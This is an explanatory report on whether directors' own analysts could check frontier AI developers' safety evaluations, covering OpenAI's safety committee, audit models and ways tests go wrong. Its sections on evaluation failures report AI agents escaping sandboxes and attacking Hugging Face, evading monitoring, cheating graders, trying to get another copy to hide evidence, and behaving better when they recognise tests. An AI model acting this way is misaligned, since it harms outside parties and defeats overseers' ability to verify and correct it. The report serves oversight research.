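# Whether an independent board staff could check a frontier AI developer's safety evaluations

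## What a board is told about safety tests, and the proposal to give it staff

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a major model, they test whether it could help someone do severe harm and whether it behaves as they intend. The company's directors, who oversee management, may then have to judge whether the release should go ahead. They rely mostly on test results produced by management, which usually wants the release because it brings in revenue and keeps the company level with its rivals. Even when acting in good faith, the people who chose the tests, ran them and wrote the summary can miss something, and a part-time director who reads only the summary has little means of noticing.

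One proposed remedy is a board staff of full-time analysts whom the board or one of its committees hires and pays, and who report to the directors. They would read the test records, perhaps repeat some of the tests, and tell directors whether the results support the conclusion they were given. No frontier developer appears to have publicly described such a unit in full, so the evidence on whether one could work comes from outsiders who worked inside AI companies in 2025 and 2026, proposals for internal audit, and people who do comparable checking in banking and medicine.

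### What the developer tests, and what reaches the directors

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or attacking a network. The test team takes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one moment in its training, and gives it tasks that stand in for the harm, such as breaking into a practice network or solving laboratory problems that an amateur weapon-maker would get stuck on. Software called a harness runs the model through the tasks, gives it tools, and keeps a transcript of everything it reads, writes and does. Human or automated graders score the transcripts, and the team compares the score with the threshold above which the company's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

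An alignment evaluation tests a model's behavior more than its ability. Testers put the model in situations where it could deceive people or go beyond its instructions, and see whether it does.

This work produces two kinds of document. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its test results and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the cards for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, contained the findings of outside testers who tried to make the models misbehave, the company's own evaluations of severe risks, and an overview of the safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its employees can safely use a new model inside the company because the model cannot carry out a serious attack, and because monitoring software would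 catch an attempt. A critic can then challenge either part of the argument. A safety case must include the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe enough, which a system card can omit even if all its figures are correct.

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to trial coverage carried by techyes. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the board's safety committee, described their teams when he testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One team works on guardrails and evaluations, another on the company's preparedness policy, and others on alignment, rules for model behaviour and investigations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, describes the next stage. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, an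 internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Company leadership then briefs the directors. The information is condensed at each stage, from transcripts to scores, then to a judgement about a threshold, and finally to a briefing.

Everyone who handles information about safety tests before it reaches the directors works for management, and management can also change how it gets there. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, directors without staff would learn about such a change, and its effect on the tests, mainly from the executives who made it.

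Directors have complained about this before. Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. In video testimony for the Musk trial, reported in Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she said of the board, "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed". Her testimony is first-hand evidence, but it calls for some caution because Musk's lawyers used it to support his case.

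### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best-documented attempt by a frontier developer to give particular directors responsibility for safety. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May of that year, as the company began training its next frontier model. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees were also members, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards, so the people who ran the safety work helped review it, alongside the chief executive they worked for.

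At the end of the review, in September 2024, OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. Altman left the committee, which Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, interpreted as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. The committee gained the authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. It would also approve a new framework with success criteria for launches.

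The source of the committee's information changed much less. Company leadership would brief the committee on the evaluations for major releases, and the committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and have regular contact with the safety and security teams. That contact is useful because a director can question the engineer who ran a test, but the engineer's pay and promotion still depend on management. Management also measures whether a model meets the launch criteria that the committee approves.

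In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left a nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions, several of which involve the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which the two bodies were to set out in a contract. The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit that release. When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The conditions in the Delaware Department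 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are much the same.

These powers to stop things are strong, but the SSC's rights to information are weaker. Its chair may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive on safety and security. He is therefore entitled to the same packet as the directors, and management plays a large part in deciding what goes into it.

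The committee has used its powers. In November 2025, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* whether it had ever halted a release, and he would not say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He said more at the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. The requests for data are more telling, because they suggest that the directors often found the first account insufficient and that asking had an effect. But each question went back to the people who had written that account. The dates and causes of the delays remain unknown outside the company.

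A harder case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the campaign group's reconstruction, OpenAI staff noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. Even a candid briefing in June could have included only what management understood by then, so a board analyst who read only briefings would have known no more than the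 SSC. An analyst with access to the raw records might have asked about the messages, though OpenAI's own staff had seen them and misjudged them.

The committee's newest member has run such tests himself. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He remains a senior adviser there, and in that role he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal addresses an obvious conflict of interest, but presumably also means that the committee gains his judgement without access to the government's current test results.

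Christiano will attend the corporation's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. That appears to satisfy Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, should not also sit on the corporation's board. Not For Private Gain had listed that condition as unmet before Christiano's appointment.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these estimates subjective beliefs. He wrote that he hoped to bring the SSC "expertise and assistance", and that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His arrival improves the questions the committee can ask, but he is one director who also holds another post, and a single release can generate far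 more transcripts than one person could read.

### Whether the committee has anyone working for it

Nothing public shows that the SSC has its own staff or budget. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain looked for evidence that the nonprofit had personnel dedicated to overseeing the corporation and found none, although the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The group is a critic that opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI may have arrangements it has not disclosed. But when Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he also indicated that it did not. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the corporation was the part that "ensures safety". A year earlier, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of the company, told O'Brien that he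 was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff".

The legal basis for hiring seems to exist already. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the corporation must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the personnel and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models, research, tools and employees. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. On a plain reading, its directors could insist on model access and computing power for a team of analysts. The clause is less useful for supplying the analysts, because employees on loan would return to the corporation, and a board's staff must be people whose careers don't depend on management. The Foundation could afford to hire such people directly. Not For Private Gain valued its stake in the corporation at close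 to $200 billion, and in March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a different outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, a proportion that was to grow over time to a majority. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, since superseded, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead, then shared the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Trust before release. Unlike the SSC, which can stop a particular model, the trustees influence who the directors are. Under both arrangements, the company's own employees prepare most of what the directors read.

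### Where the idea of a board staff comes from

*Board 3.0*, by the law professors Gilson and Gordon (2019), proposed giving some directors of American public companies their own analysts. It argued that boards of part-time independent directors cannot keep up with the companies they oversee. These boards typically meet every two months, and management shapes the agenda and selects the information. The paper called their members "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". Its example was JPMorgan Chase, whose revenue grew from $1.8 billion in 1976 to $99.6 billion in 2017 while its board shrank by half, and which lost $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" trading affair on positions that were supposed to reduce risk. Gilson and Gordon based their remedy on private equity firms, whose senior staff and analysts spend thousands of hours a year monitoring each company the firm owns.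 A public company could add a few "empowered" directors, who would sit on a strategy review committee and draw on an internal "strategic analysis office", with outside consultants where needed. Long-term stock would make up most of these directors' pay, and term limits would reduce the risk that management captured them. Gilson and Gordon conceded that the office would cost money and that friction with executives could follow, so they offered the model as an option for firms complex enough to justify it.

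The proposal to give boards their own staff was meant for business strategy, and it left compliance to the ordinary part-time directors. It would need adapting for safety tests. Paying the staff in company stock, as it suggests, would plainly be wrong when they may have to advise against a launch. But its argument about information applies more strongly to safety tests. A bank's directors can at least look at the share price, a measure of performance that management does not write, whereas no market price shows whether a model can help to build a weapon. Directors get an independent measure of that only if someone other than management does the testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes pilots of this kind with four outside organisations.

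Corporate governance already has a standard function for checking management on the board's behalf, called internal audit. It is the third line in the three lines model of risk management, which most listed companies use and which is especially common in finance. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are responsible for the risks they take. The second line is the specialists in risk, compliance or security who support and challenge them. Internal audit is also inside the company, but it is independent of the managers it examines and gives the board its own assurance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that AI companies should adopt internal audit, but warned that senior management can capture it and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise a practice that does not work.

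At a frontier developer, the researchers who train models and the teams that ship them would be the first line. The evaluation and preparedness teams belong mostly to the second, since they challenge the product teams but answer to the same executives. A board staff would belong with internal audit in the third line and also report to the directors, but its work would be more technical. Internal audit, as Schuett defines it, evaluates whether a company's risk management is adequate and effective, so an auditor might establish that the company has a sound procedure for testing a model's hacking skills and follows it. But a test team can follow that procedure exactly and still report a score that is too low because it gave the model poor tools or too little time. The board's staff would have to read the test transcripts to catch that.

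## Deciding what to check: how safety evaluations go wrong

A board analyst can check a result that management reports at five depths: reading the documents, reading and re-scoring the transcripts, re-running the tests, designing new tests, or investigating how the company trained the model. Deeper checks take longer and need more access to the company's systems, so a small staff has to decide which mistakes it is worried about before it decides how deep to go.

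### The five depths of check

Suppose a developer tests a new model's hacking ability on 40 practice networks. The model breaks into 12 of them, the company's threshold is 20, and the directors' briefing puts the model below the threshold. (These numbers are invented.)

An analyst who reads documents would compare the briefing with the full evaluation report, the system card and the company's safety policy. She might find that last year's policy set the threshold at 10, that the team tested an earlier checkpoint than the one about to ship, or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did mostly this kind of check when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR used the report, the system card, outside research, its own measurements of the model and some nonpublic evidence from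 Anthropic. But an analyst who only reads documents can't discover a fact that nobody wrote down. If the harness crashed in ten of the 28 failed attempts and the team counted the crashes as failures, the documents could all be consistent but wrong.

Re-scoring would find the crashes. An analyst who regrades the transcripts herself can see whether the model refused the task, ran out of time one step from success, or cheated. But she needs the right transcripts. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI in July and August 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators had to ask how the company had put its datasets together, and that they requested a fuller set of transcripts than the one they first received. An analyst can't read everything, and the rarer the problem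 she is looking for, the more transcripts she needs to sample. She also can't learn from old transcripts what the model would have done with better tools.

She has to re-run the test to do that. She could first repeat it with the same settings, to see whether breaking into 12 networks was luck, and then give the model more computing budget or a better harness. If the model then breaks into 24 networks, the directors face a different decision. But a re-run uses the original tasks, so it can't show whether the practice networks resemble real ones.

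An analyst who designs new tests can cover what the company's tests left out, for example by adding networks with active defenders or testing for a danger that the company's team had not considered. New tests can have faults of their own, and they take time that a release schedule may not allow. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the GPT-6 Astra model before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio narrowed its assessment. A voluntary industry standard describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. A staff inside the company could prepare its tests months earlier, before the final model exists.

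An investigation of training covers the data the company used, the behaviour it rewarded and the checkpoints it saved. It offers the best chance of learning whether a model does well on safety tests because it behaves well or because it learned in training to look good. But it requires access to some of the company's most closely guarded information, and directors would learn little from it alone about how capable the finished model is.

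More thorough testing doesn't remove the need to trust management. An analyst who re-runs every test on a checkpoint that management gives her still trusts that the company will release that checkpoint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) rates how much outside auditors must trust the company on a separate scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A board staff might find some of this easier because it works inside the company all year, but it would be unwise to assume so.

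### Weak elicitation and different harnesses

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and no one can tell from the score alone that this has happened.

The clearest published measurement of the effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to weapons or hacking. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. In September 2026 the test's maintainers ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, through the games under two harnesses and published both results the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

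The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness but never fell below 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, even with the reasoning setting at "none". The gap wasn't due to spending either, since the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000. A test team could therefore spend a lot, use the highest reasoning setting, and still report a score far below what the model can do.

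Both scores are valid. The Standard harness is good for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. But it would be a mistake to use the lower score to judge whether a model could help an attacker. For that, a company should test with the best harness an attacker could realistically obtain. If this had been a hacking test with a threshold of 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model reached it.

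Reading documents is enough to catch one version of this mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. A board could easily get a chart with the same flaw, and an analyst could spot it by asking which harness produced each number. To find out that a harness is too weak, she would normally have to re-run the test with a stronger one. The stronger harness may leave her less to read afterwards. ARC Prize, for example, can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

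### Scoring choices

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its usual harness. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

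METR (2026) published three estimates from these runs:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But it might have been able to do the task honestly if cheating had been harder, so counting a failure may understate its ability. Finding a hole in a test environment is also a skill that matters for security. Leaving the attempts out avoids this dispute, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for measuring a capable model. As a result, the upper end of the interval is more than five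 years of full-time human work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and it may well be right. But a director who read only that an independent evaluator had cleared the model would not know that the evaluator's own measurement was inconclusive, or that some of the remaining evidence came from management.

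If a report is as candid as METR's, someone who only reads documents can see the problem. If the report gives only the 11.3-hour estimate, an analyst would have to re-score the transcripts, starting with a few dozen of the longest tasks because they affect the estimate most. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so re-running the tasks with a clearer ban on cheating might also produce more usable data.

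### Faulty test items

The questions in an evaluation can be wrong. SWE-bench Pro is a programming test built from the histories of real software projects. A model writes code for a new feature, and hidden tests check whether the code works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older test, which it called increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material had got into models' training data. By July, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrawn the recommendation.

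OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI looked for broken tasks among the 731 public ones. An automated filter examined the tasks together with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the whole set. Separately, five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. OpenAI did not give the 445 tasks that passed the filter the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

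These flaws can raise or lower a score. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct code failed. Others checked so little that incomplete code passed. Frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. If the audit is right that 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%, so some of the 80.3% must have come from tasks that the reviewers considered broken. Loose tests could account for part of it, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

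Having experts write a test doesn't prevent such errors. The research organisation Epoch AI had mathematicians write and vet the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a final figure of 42%. In its June update, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

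Neither benchmark directly tests for a severe harm, but OpenAI warns in its audit that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Tests for weapons knowledge probably contain similar mistakes, and fewer outsiders can look for them because developers have good reason to keep the questions private. The overly strict tests are the greater worry for a release decision because they make a model look less capable than it is.

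Re-scoring is deep enough to catch most faulty items if the analyst has the questions and reference answers as well as the transcripts. AI tools can do much of the first pass, as they did for OpenAI and Epoch, but they miss some faults. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers chose loose tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. An analyst who leaves all the reading to software could therefore miss many false passes.

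### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In one example published by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, a model told not to use code writes that people inspecting the conversation will see if it does. In another, a model given an impossible coding task considers what hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

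Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that this awareness changed the results, with models taking fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. A good score on an alignment evaluation may therefore partly reflect the model's ability to recognise the test. The measured rates probably understate the problem, because researchers can count only awareness that a model puts into words.

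Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. According to NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that the field is losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve any long-term goal. Both could be right, since Selsam's concern is whether anyone will be able to gather the same evidence about later models.

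An analyst who re-scores transcripts can count how often a model mentions being in a test. To learn whether recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, she would have to re-run it without the clues that gave it away and compare the results. Recognition is much harder to detect when the model doesn't write it down, so the model's training history becomes important. If the software that assigns rewards in training can see the chain of thought, it may reward reasoning that looks good, and the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out.

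Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have changed its development process after the first such error. In the case of Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid the practice, and METR helped to clear up the resulting confusion. *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the blog thezvi, lists more exposure of this kind in its coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A careful reader could now find these errors in Anthropic's disclosures, but before Anthropic disclosed them, someone would have had to examine the training itself. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks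 of loss of control* includes such an examination in its proposed alignment assessment, which covers whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

### Test environments that were not sealed

Hacking tests are supposed to take place in sealed environments, where the model can attack only practice targets. In 2026, models got out of several of these environments. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a vulnerability, then attacked Hugging Face in July. Charnock and colleagues list two further disclosures. Anthropic found three incidents in which models reached the internet through misconfigured environments and gained access to the production systems of three organisations. Press reports in August described a similar misconfiguration at Meta, where a model compromised another company's systems.

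Harm to outsiders is the main concern, but an open environment also makes the test result unreliable. A model with internet access can look up solutions or use outside tools, so a score that the company attributes to the model alone may be partly due to that help.

Documents are little help here, because they contain the mistaken description of the environment. An analyst who re-scored the transcripts could look for connections to outside addresses. She would find them only after the event, but that would still be useful, since Anthropic's incidents initially went undetected. If she re-ran the test, she could try to reach the internet from inside the environment before starting the model. This simple check might have caught the misconfigurations at Anthropic and Meta, but probably not the vulnerability at OpenAI, which the agents had to discover and exploit.

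The transcripts may also be incomplete. OpenAI's agents evaded its internal monitoring during the July attack, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR in June included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. A board staff that relies on transcripts should therefore also check whether the recording is complete.

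### From a test score to real harm

Even if every test so far is sound, directors may not know what the score means outside the test. A model that answers expert questions about virology might or might not help an amateur with no lab experience. Mallen told NPR it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond a test's specific settings.

Hong and colleagues addressed the gap for biology in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, they assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

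Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it completed the core sequence of tasks, or about four people and five people respectively. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

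The trial is good evidence that AI models with strong scores on written biology tests did not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that they gave no advantage at all, because so few people finished. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026 or about trained biologists. A developer that cites it in a safety case for a new model would be relying on results from models more than a year older.

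An analyst who reads the safety case can notice that kind of leap, but she can't supply the missing evidence by re-scoring or re-running the written test, because the test measures the wrong thing. Someone has to design a study closer to the real activity. A trial with 153 people over a summer is too large for a small staff to run before each release, so the staff's practical role would be to point out what is missing and ask the directors to commission the work.

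### Matching the check to the error

The entries in this table are judgements based on the cases above, and a particular company's records could make any of the checks easier or harder.

| Error | Reading documents | Re-scoring transcripts | Re-running tests | Designing new tests | Investigating training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation or a different harness | Catches mismatched comparisons | Shows crashes and missing tools | Catches it | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
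| Scoring choices | Catches it if the report gives the alternatives | Catches it | Shows whether instructions affect cheating | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Faulty test items | Rarely catches it | Catches most | Gives a corrected score | Replaces bad items | Rarely needed |
| Evaluation awareness that the model writes down | Catches it if reported | Catches it | Measures its effect | Makes the test more realistic | Shows when it arose |
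| Evaluation awareness that the model does not write down | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it | May catch it | Best chance |
| Unsealed test environment | Misses it | Catches it afterwards, if the record is complete | Can catch a misconfiguration beforehand | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| Gap between the test and real harm | Shows the gap | Misses it | Misses it | Measures it | Rarely needed |

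Dangerous-capability results are generally easier to re-run than alignment results. A hacking test has a clear outcome, since the model either gets into the practice network or it doesn't. An analyst with the same checkpoint, harness and budget can repeat it and compare her number with management's. If she gets the model to complete an attack that the test team reported as beyond it, the directors know the original conclusion was wrong. If she fails too, they learn much less, because her elicitation could also be weak. Laboratory trials are an exception because they are very expensive to repeat.

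An alignment evaluation is usually meant to support a claim that a model won't do something, and the claim covers far more situations than anyone can test. If an analyst repeats the evaluation and the model behaves well again, she has learned little about rare failures, and the model may have recognised the test both times. Often there isn't a single score to reproduce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to an earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk", and adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. To check these judgements, an analyst would have to review the evidence and reasoning behind them.

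Even a drop in observed misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It considered this impossible to settle with ordinary pre-release testing, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

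## Checking one model before release, step by step

A board staff would have only weeks to check a model before its release. Fifteen working days seems realistic if the analysts prepare their tests in advance. In that time they could check the few claims the release depends on, but not repeat the developer's whole testing programme. No developer has published a timetable for such a staff, so the days given for each step are estimates.

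### METR's claim-by-claim check of Anthropic's risk report

METR did something close to this job from outside a company in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, defined as harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

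According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early checkpoint.

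METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant capability, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen those answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's.

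The checklist exposed Anthropic's confusion about how it had trained Opus 4. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR uncovered this by asking a precise question and a follow-up, without running any new tests.

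METR graded 16 claims on whether the reasoning was good, whether the information was adequate, and whether it agreed. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, and found no problem serious enough to overturn the main conclusion. But it had three significant disagreements. It thought Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, so a chain of thought with no sign of one was weaker evidence than Anthropic believed. For similar reasons, it thought the model might recognise alignment tests without writing that down. It also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

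The review had limits. METR managed to interview only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's answers. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and the argument relied partly on those estimates. It used its own earlier measurements of Claude models but made no new ones for the review. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, though it made no changes. A check like this can find an honest mistake, but a company that set out to mislead METR could probably have succeeded.

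It also took almost ten weeks, for models already on sale. A board staff facing an approaching release date would have to be more selective.

### Days 1 and 2: list the claims and rank them

The analysts start with the paper that management will give the directors and work backwards. For each statement, they ask whether the directors would decide differently if that statement were false. Management may not have done this itself. METR complained that Anthropic's report did not identify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion.

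The staff should send its list to management and ask whether it fairly describes the argument. This takes a day, but it prevents a dispute in the third week about whether anyone relied on a claim that has just failed. If management replaces a claim with something like "the model has appropriate safeguards", the check is already going wrong, because no test result could contradict the new wording.

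The analysts then rank the claims by consequence (how much harm could follow if the claim is false) and fragility (how easily it could be false). A claim is fragile if it depends on one test, a handful of runs, an older model or one person's judgement, or if the score is close to the threshold. Here is an invented example for a model called Model X:

| Management's claim | Evidence | Consequence | Fragility | Planned check |
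|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It cannot take over an undefended company network on its own | No successes in 10 runs | High | High | Re-run with a larger computing budget |
| 2. It does not conceal its actions from users | No cases in 200 transcripts | High | High | Search 3,000 transcripts |
| 3. Monitoring software would catch it exceeding its instructions | The security team's own trials | High | Unknown | Stage incidents |
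| 4. It gives novices no significant help in the laboratory | A trial of older models | High | High | Read the evidence and report the gap |
| 5. It refuses requests for harmful code as often as the previous model | 2,000 graded requests | Medium | Low | Re-score 200 |

A small staff could closely examine only about three or four claims in the time available, and it will be tempted to choose the ones that are easiest to test. In this example, claim 5 would produce the tidiest result, but claim 3 matters more, and the staff needs the security team's cooperation to examine it.

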